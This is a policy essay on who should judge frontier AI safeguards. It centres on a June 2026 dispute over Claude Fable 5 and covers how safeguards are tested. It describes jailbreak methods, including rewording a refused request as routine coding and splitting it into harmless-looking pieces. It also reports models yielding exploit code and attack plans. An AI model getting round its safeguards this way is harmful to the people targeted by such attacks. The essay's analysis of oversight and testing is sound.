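# Who Judges Frontier AI Safeguards When Developers and Governments Disagree

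## What a dispute over safeguards is about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then serve many different applications. The models that qualify change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both companies have since released much stronger models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as other developers of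 frontier models.

A model that can help a hospital find and repair flaws in its software can also help someone find those flaws to break in. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures to prevent misuse of a model or harm from it. A dispute over safeguards begins when a developer and a government disagree about whether those measures are good enough or go too far.

### Safeguards and how they fail

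Most frontier models have more than one kind of safeguard. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions on culturing a dangerous pathogen. They may also add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers during the conversation and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If a user asks for a program to break into a bank's server, the classifier can block the request even if the main model would have complied. Monitoring looks for patterns of use afterwards. An analyst might notice that one account has spent a week asking about the weak points of a single electricity company, and close the account. Developers can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, but released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model,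 to the general public with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this layering "defense in depth", because each layer sometimes fails but an attacker has to get past all of them.

Stricter safeguards hinder honest users. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A programmer who asks for help finding a bug in their own code may have the request blocked.

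A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, for instance by wording a request in an unusual way. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks behaviour within the safety margin but nothing clearly dangerous. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. If so, someone will eventually find a jailbreak for every model, and finding one is by itself weak evidence that the developer has done a bad job.

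Uplift is a better guide to the danger. It measures how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. If a free, weaker model gives the same answer, the jailbreak provides almost no uplift. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with several partner companies that scores uplift, which it calls "capability gain". The scale also scores how many harmful tasks a technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. In June 2026 the company wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

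### Fact, standard and authority

A single dispute over safeguards can involve many issues. Suppose a developer releases a model with a classifier that is meant to block requests for code that attacks industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and valves. A ministry receives a tip that a user can get working attack code by splitting the request into a dozen innocent-looking pieces. The ministry calls the safeguards inadequate, and the developer disagrees.

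A dispute over safeguards is partly a factual one about what people can make the safeguards let through. Testers can answer that question by experiment. They try a technique for getting past the safeguards a thousand times, count the successes, and give the same task to people who have only older, freely available tools. Suppose the technique works 30 times in a thousand and saves a skilled attacker about a day compared with using the older tools, and that both the developer and the government accept these figures.

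The developer and the ministry may still disagree, because the figures don't establish how much protection is enough. The developer thinks it is tolerable to save an already skilled attacker a day of work, and points out that a stricter classifier would also block the engineers who repair water systems. The ministry thinks water utilities update their software so slowly that saving an attacker any time is too much. More test runs would not resolve this disagreement. The two sides lack an adequacy standard, a rule for how much protection is enough, and writing one means weighing the risk to some people against the benefit to others.

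Now suppose they agree that the protection falls short. The developer wants to keep the model online during the three weeks it needs to retrain the classifier, but the ministry wants it offline tonight. This is a dispute about authority, and the law has to settle whether a statute lets the ministry order the model offline, on what conditions, and for how long. Whether the ministry has that power is a separate question from whether it is right about the facts.

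The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the example, because a tester has to decide which harms to look for before measuring anything, and that choice already depends on some idea of what matters. Still, people who design institutions use a similar division. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates compliance (whether the developer follows its own published safety framework) from adequacy (whether that framework meets the federal minimum). ARI treats compliance as a technical finding that a government may delegate to private examiners. It would never delegate judgments of adequacy, arguing that they also shape what the next standard will require.

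In 2026 the United States had no public standard for deciding whether a developer could release a model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a release approved. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a specification to check against. As stated, that prediction was too pessimistic, because OpenAI got approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July, as the Center for American Progress recounts. By August the administration had a framework for vetting models before release, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had no plans to publish the framework. Participating companies can read the rules, but outsiders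 cannot check whether a given decision followed them.

By Anthropic's account, the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was also largely about the standard. The company accepted that the reported jailbreak worked. But in a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, it denied that a narrow jailbreak was a good reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

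### Four jobs, and who holds them

Any system for settling disputes over safeguards must assign four jobs: setting the standard, testing the model and its safeguards, deciding what happens next, and reviewing that decision if somebody objects. One institution can do several of these jobs.

Proposals differ mostly in how they assign the jobs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a practice common in nuclear power and aviation, in which the developer writes a structured argument that its system is safe enough, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified third parties to test models and the government to have the power to block a release based on the results. He would limit that power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss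 of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three) and protect it against political favouritism. ARI would have the government set the standards, do most of the testing and impose all the binding penalties, while the courts would review emergency orders.

Combining jobs threatens independence, because whoever holds two of them often has a stake in the outcome of the second. An agency that wrote a standard has a reason not to find that it was too weak, and an official who has already pulled a model from the market will be reluctant to find that the evidence was thin. The US Congress acted on this concern in transportation. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress placed the country's accident investigator within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974, reasoning that no agency could do such investigations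 properly unless it was separate. An investigator may have to conclude that the department's own rules helped cause a crash.

An evaluator that is formally separate from a developer can still lose its independence if the developer funds it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare evaluators that depend on developers' fees to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would bar AI companies from funding the writing of standards and direct the companies' money to shared testing tools. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects, for much the same reason, to developers choosing their own auditors. (An auditor here is a private evaluator, independent of the developer, that checks the developer's claims against a standard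 and gives an opinion.) *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes less strict conditions, under which evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result.

In practice, developers have kept most of the jobs involved in judging safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work, which developers bring in when, and in as much depth as, they expect to be most useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that promises outside stress tests of safeguards only "if we deem" that a release warrants them. A company working this way writes the standard, chooses whether anyone else tests against it, and makes the decision.

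Government-centred plans have a similar weakness. ARI's blueprint emphasizes independence from industry, but one government would write the standards, examine the developers and impose the penalties, so a developer that disagrees with the examiners would depend heavily on the courts.

### Too weak or too restrictive

A government may want more protection than a developer offers or, as a customer, may find the developer's limits too tight. Most discussion assumes that the government wants more protection, as in the June 2026 order against Fable 5. Earlier in 2026, however, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic's Claude to be available for "any lawful use". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting* reports that the company refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and on mass surveillance of US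 citizens.

A complaint that safeguards are too restrictive can mean two different things. A classifier may block ordinary work by mistake, which testers can measure much as they measure jailbreaks. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to settle the June dispute flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, so fixing one complaint can worsen another. Or the developer may forbid a use on purpose, as Anthropic did with autonomous weapons. In that case there is little to test, because the parties disagree about what the rule should be and who gets to set it.

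A government can try to prevent companies from cutting off its own access to AI while ordering a company to cut off others. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed US national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable or block an AI system the military depends on. A week later, as Just Security points out, the same administration compelled Anthropic to cut off allied governments from a model that some of them were using to find vulnerabilities in critical systems.

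### Why few people would trust one side alone

The usual argument against letting developers judge their own safeguards is about incentives. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, says companies have very strong commercial reasons to launch fast, which puts pressure on any check before release to be quick. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says "regulation should never come from industry", just as a referee in sport cannot come from one of the teams. Tom Wheeler takes the same view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. ARI adds that a developer can rewrite its own safety commitments whenever it likes. Even a careful developer's judgment does not bind its careless competitors, and Adam Gleave of the research firm FAR.AI told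 Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

Critics of government control worry about abuse and competence. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that no president should have sole control over releases. If the rules are secret, he writes, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival that the president's family had invested in release its own. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the June order an escalation in "the politicization of AI", in remarks quoted by Just Security.

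The doubts about competence come mostly from Hyperdimensional, where Ball argues that agencies cannot match the pay, computing power or speed needed to audit these companies well. He prefers private auditors under government licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leans toward government-run assessment because, with only about five frontier developers to examine, it could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Ball's argument seems stronger as a description of the US government in mid-2026 than as a claim about what governments can do, since a legislature could remove most of the obstacles he lists.

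Few people in this dispute take an extreme position. Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and access to the courts. Amodei, who runs an AI developer, asks for a government power to block releases. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes independent oversight without a standing government veto. They disagree about who should test models and who should have the power to restrict or block them.

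So far, US practice has changed only in testing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The minimum standards for technical controls, due a month after the hiring deadline, are to be internal, and a committee of each company's board is to review compliance.

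## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic has published a good deal about the episode. The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials, a post by a presidential adviser and a few answers at a congressional hearing, so it is harder to check.

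### Testing and launch

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's models. In April the company had released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, vetted organisations that use the model to repair their own systems. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. It cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when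 the government asked.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, so Fable 5's safeguards have to restrict powerful capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a Firefox test in which the model, with its safeguards off, wrote a complete working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, succeeded in 8.8%. In Fable 5, a probe screens the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

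Anthropic concluded before the launch that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and much of the evidence is consistent with that. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. Those participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, but a private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreak.

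The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, got further. Within a few hours of testing the final launch version, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long one. UK AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched. It called these results interim and warned against treating the time they took as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

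Anthropic knew, and had published, that skilled testers could get past some of the protection. An administration official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) faults the company for releasing the model even though it knew a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic did know this, but the same would be true of other developers and their models if Anthropic is right that nobody can yet make a model fully jailbreak-proof.

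It is unclear what the government thought of the launch beforehand. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says only that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. Officials say that Anthropic failed to "honor" an executive order of 2 June, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. Fable 5 came out a week after the order.

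### Amazon's report and the order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and belongs to Project Glasswing. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. She said the model refused the researchers' first request but complied when they reworded it as ordinary programming work (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

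Nobody has explained publicly why Amazon was running the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. The White House asked the NSA to help review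 the vulnerabilities, and the agency replied that it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

An Anthropic source says the government called the company at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". In the formal order, which arrived at 5:21 pm, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used export-control powers to require a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US rules can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had shut off both models worldwide.

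The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and was available only to vetted partners, so the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not fully explain it. Officials also seem to have worried about who could get access to the underlying model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. How it came to suspect this is unclear. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If both accounts are right, Anthropic was responding that Friday to only some of the White House's reasons for the order.

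### Where the accounts conflict

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which Sacks says the account is what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. His account is therefore at least partly second-hand, although other officials have since told reporters much the same.

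| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the bypass | Narrow; it found minor, already known flaws that other public models also find | It opened up dangerous cyber capabilities that the guardrails should have kept from the public |
| Willingness to fix it | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Amodei refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model |
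| Warning before the order | A 90-minute deadline with no earlier sign of a national security concern | Hours of talks, with the order as a last resort |

Anthropic's best evidence on how serious the findings were is a comparison with other models. Anthropic gave the same material to less capable models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It says every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5.

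Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and it covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. It does not show what the same technique could have drawn from Fable 5 on a harder target, where the underlying model is far more capable than the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those stronger abilities. The NSA's view that someone could remove the guardrails seems to go further than Amazon's examples, but there is no public account of what the agency tried or whether it tested anything beyond those examples.

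The exploit code is the weakest point in Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, mentions only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company disclosed the exploit demonstration on 30 June but still described the behaviour as routine defensive work. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should stop, and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By Anthropic's own rules, the model seems to have done something it should not have, even if many weaker models would have done the same.

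Moussouris sides with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings warranted. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. Moussouris has advised the government on cybersecurity, and she gave her opinion under her own name, which few on the other side have done. But Anthropic chose her, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she was the only outside expert known to have seen Amazon's report.

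The evidence that Anthropic refused to act is mixed. It kept Fable 5 online well past the 90-minute deadline when officials first asked it to take the model down, and it said publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. Whether it also refused to repair the bypass is disputed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. The company built a fix within 18 days, but by then the loss of its most powerful product had given it a strong reason to do so. Mowshowitz thinks there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway.

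### From shutdown to relaunch

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say is impossible with current methods. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough instead, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

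On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, which has more safeguards. That sequence makes sense if officials trusted a short list of approved users more than Fable 5's classifiers, and it suggests that concern about who had access weighed heavily. Allies had to wait longer for access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order.

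Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk of their reaching the wrong users. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, did the evaluation. DW reports that his letter also listed commitments by Anthropic, such as looking for security risks and dealing with them before others find them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

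The main technical change was a new safety classifier that Anthropic, working with the government, trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would work against a determined attacker, who would study it and change their approach.

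The improvement came with more false alarms for honest users doing routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for these extra false alarms, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the 99% figure. Merely asking for secure code had already triggered the original safeguards, according to a security researcher cited by SC Media. Days after the relaunch, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Moussouris had written that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. By Anthropic's figures, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the rise in false alarms is close to what she predicted.

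Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic makes this claim in one sentence of an announcement and gives no numbers, methods or dates. If this summary is fair, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards whose failure had helped prompt the department's order. The two positions can be consistent, since safeguards may be stronger than any before them and still too weak for a model this capable, but someone then has to decide how strong they must be.

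### What the process lacked

There was no agreed standard before the order, and this is the best-established gap in the process. Anthropic complained about it, but the government's own conduct also suggests it. Officials asked at different times for a fix to one bypass, for guardrails that nobody could get past, and for assurances about where the models might end up. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government before release. That statement covers when a developer needs approval but not how to get it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases.

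Anthropic's first statement gives a more one-sided account of the written evidence than the record supports. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, also reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both reports can be accurate if the letter named this danger without showing why these models made it likely. Independent reporting therefore supports the complaint that the letter lacked detail, but Anthropic is the only source for its further claim that the government had given it nothing but verbal evidence of the bypass. The company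 did have Amazon's report by then, though it could say only that it believed the report was the basis of the order.

Outsiders know the letter, Amazon's report and the NSA's review only through press accounts and the descriptions of people who have read them.

The dispute also had no neutral tester, at least in public view. Amazon was a major investor in the company it reported on. According to the Post, the NSA had wanted export controls before it reviewed the bypass. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models and picked the outside expert. CAISI had the expertise, but it belongs to the department that issued the order, and its findings are public only in Anthropic's summary. None of this proves that any of them was wrong, and the government may have done careful work in private. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the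 risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had found before 12 June, which would be the most useful evidence for judging whether the order was justified. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it did not need to.

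The most contested point is whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer. Its source describes a sudden ultimatum, while an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Even by Anthropic's account, its executives had some chance to answer. They told officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, and the order came almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline had passed. But if the government never specified the threat, as the company says, Amodei had to guess which finding to rebut. He was also arguing by telephone with the same officials who were preparing the order. Neither side describes an opportunity to reply in writing or to put the case to anyone else.

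Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, but the government announced no date by which it would review the order or decide whether a repair was good enough. On 18 June, with the talks stalled, Anthropic's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was "very confident" the models would return "in the coming days". Fable 5 returned almost two weeks later. Sacks had named fixing the bypass as a condition for lifting the controls, but without an agreed test for a fix, nobody outside the talks could tell how close Anthropic was to meeting it.

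## Testing safeguards and deciding what counts as adequate

An agreed test for the June repair would have specified which attacker the safeguards had to stop, how many attempts that attacker could make, and what result counted as a pass. Evaluators can settle the first two before testing, but the pass mark depends on an adequacy standard. People disagree about which standard to use, so the same results can support opposite conclusions about a model.

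### How to run a test

Testing a safeguard starts with defining the threat. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests starting with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and then listing the skills, tools and resources an attacker would need. Attackers range from novices to professional hacking groups that can spend months on one target. Whether anyone can get dangerous help from a model is too vague to test, so evaluators need a narrower question, such as whether two competent programmers who have never worked on pump controllers can use ordinary paid accounts to get code that stops one within a week. Two evaluators could run that same test and compare results.

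The evaluator then decides how skilled the testers are, how long they have and how much of the system they can see. These choices affect the results. UK AISI's testers, for example, got noticeably further with Fable 5 in a few days than in a few hours. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research firm FAR.AI instead tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much money an attacker would need to reliably get each one to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to break, while the testers did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An official without technical training can probably understand a price more easily than a success rate, but the price will fall as attackers share what works.

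Evaluators need both automated attacks and human experts. An automated test makes the same attempts on every model, which allows fair comparisons. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's normal performance and its performance under attack. The security company Gray Swan keeps the test questions for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of models' training data. But automated tests mostly try attacks that somebody has already thought of, whereas experts adapt to the defences they encounter. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), UK AISI needed only six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

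Someone also has to check the answers that get past the safeguards, because a model may answer a request it should have refused and still be wrong or too vague to be useful. Specialists in the relevant field should grade the answers, ideally without knowing which model produced them, and should run any attack code against an isolated copy of the target. If only a few of a model's many answers work, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so the model is less help to someone who lacks that expertise.

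To measure uplift, the evaluator gives the same task to similar people who have only search engines, public hacking tools and older models. Testing the model with its safeguards off also helps, because it shows how much the safeguards block. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave UK AISI test models without any guardrails when the institute examined GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. If the unprotected model is no better than a search engine at the task, even a complete failure of the safeguards does little damage.

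After a fix, the evaluator repeats the original technique, tries variations on it, and has experts who know about the fix try new attacks on the model. The evaluator should also count how many harmless requests the repaired system now refuses.

### What the numbers can prove

If testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failed attempts and no successes, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

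The private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which produced a jailbreak. If those were independent attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts is also likely to fail against a persistent attacker. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In Gray Swan's published per-attempt results for November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons broke OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on Astra and about 12 on Neon, which are small numbers for someone who can automate the requests.

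Real attempts, however, are not independent. If 1% of techniques always work and the rest never do, the average block rate is 99%, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independent attempts would give. An attacker who already knows a working technique succeeds every time. Real attackers improve their odds by learning from refusals, but the developer may notice the pattern and close the account after the tenth attempt. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small rates add up, but it is a poor forecast of any particular attacker's success.

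Failed attacks are also weaker evidence when the attempts are not independent. If 40 people had each sent the competition 50 variations on one idea of their own, the 2,000 submissions would have tested only about 40 ideas. The upper bound on the share of ideas that work would then be about 7%, not 0.15%. An evaluator who reports "no successes in 2,000 attempts" should say how many people made them and how different the attempts were.

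Not every answer that gets past a classifier is harmful. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and a tenth of the answers that get through would help an attacker, the harmful rate is 0.1% per attempt, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent attempts is about 10%. Anthropic goes further about the June technique, claiming that the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Its announcement includes no examples, so outsiders can't check this claim.

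### What a stricter classifier costs

Most people who ask a model about cybersecurity are not attackers, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will come from honest users. Suppose a model receives a million such requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers. One classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 legitimate requests. A stricter version catches 99 but blocks 5% of the rest, or about 50,000. The stricter classifier stops four more malicious requests and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones. With either classifier, over 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

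Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the four attackers would have done. Interrupting 40,000 coding sessions may be justified if one of them would have shut down a hospital, but the stricter setting achieves nothing if all four could have got the same answer from a free model. False alarms also do less harm when the user still gets some answer, which often happens with Fable 5 because it usually passes blocked requests to a weaker model.

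Some of these errors come from missing information, so better training of the classifier won't remove them. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Exploit development is high-risk dual use because criminals and the professionals whom companies hire to test their defences both do it, and the two may send identical requests. Anthropic says it will block high-risk dual use until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin.

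An evaluation that counts only harmful answers rewards a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Measuring both is an improvement, but anyone who merges the two kinds of error into one score has to decide how many wrongly refused requests are as bad as one harmful answer. A software company and a defence ministry would probably choose different weights, so an evaluator in a dispute should report the two error rates separately.

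### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling their developers. These were the four most used chatbots as of April. GAO published the results in November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each chatbot one scenario and a letter from A to D, so readers can't tell which results belong to which company's product.

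All four chatbots produced attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. The plans included a method of attack and specific targets, and two gave an exact date and time. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them all with common techniques. GAO staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised them on which parts they could safely verify. GAO concluded that the information was enough to plan and carry out an attack. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

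The tests are good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards on all four products. GAO also checked whether the output would work, while many jailbreak tests only count bypasses. The tests can't show how often the safeguards fail, because they yield one outcome per product. They also can't be used to rank the products, because each faced only one scenario.

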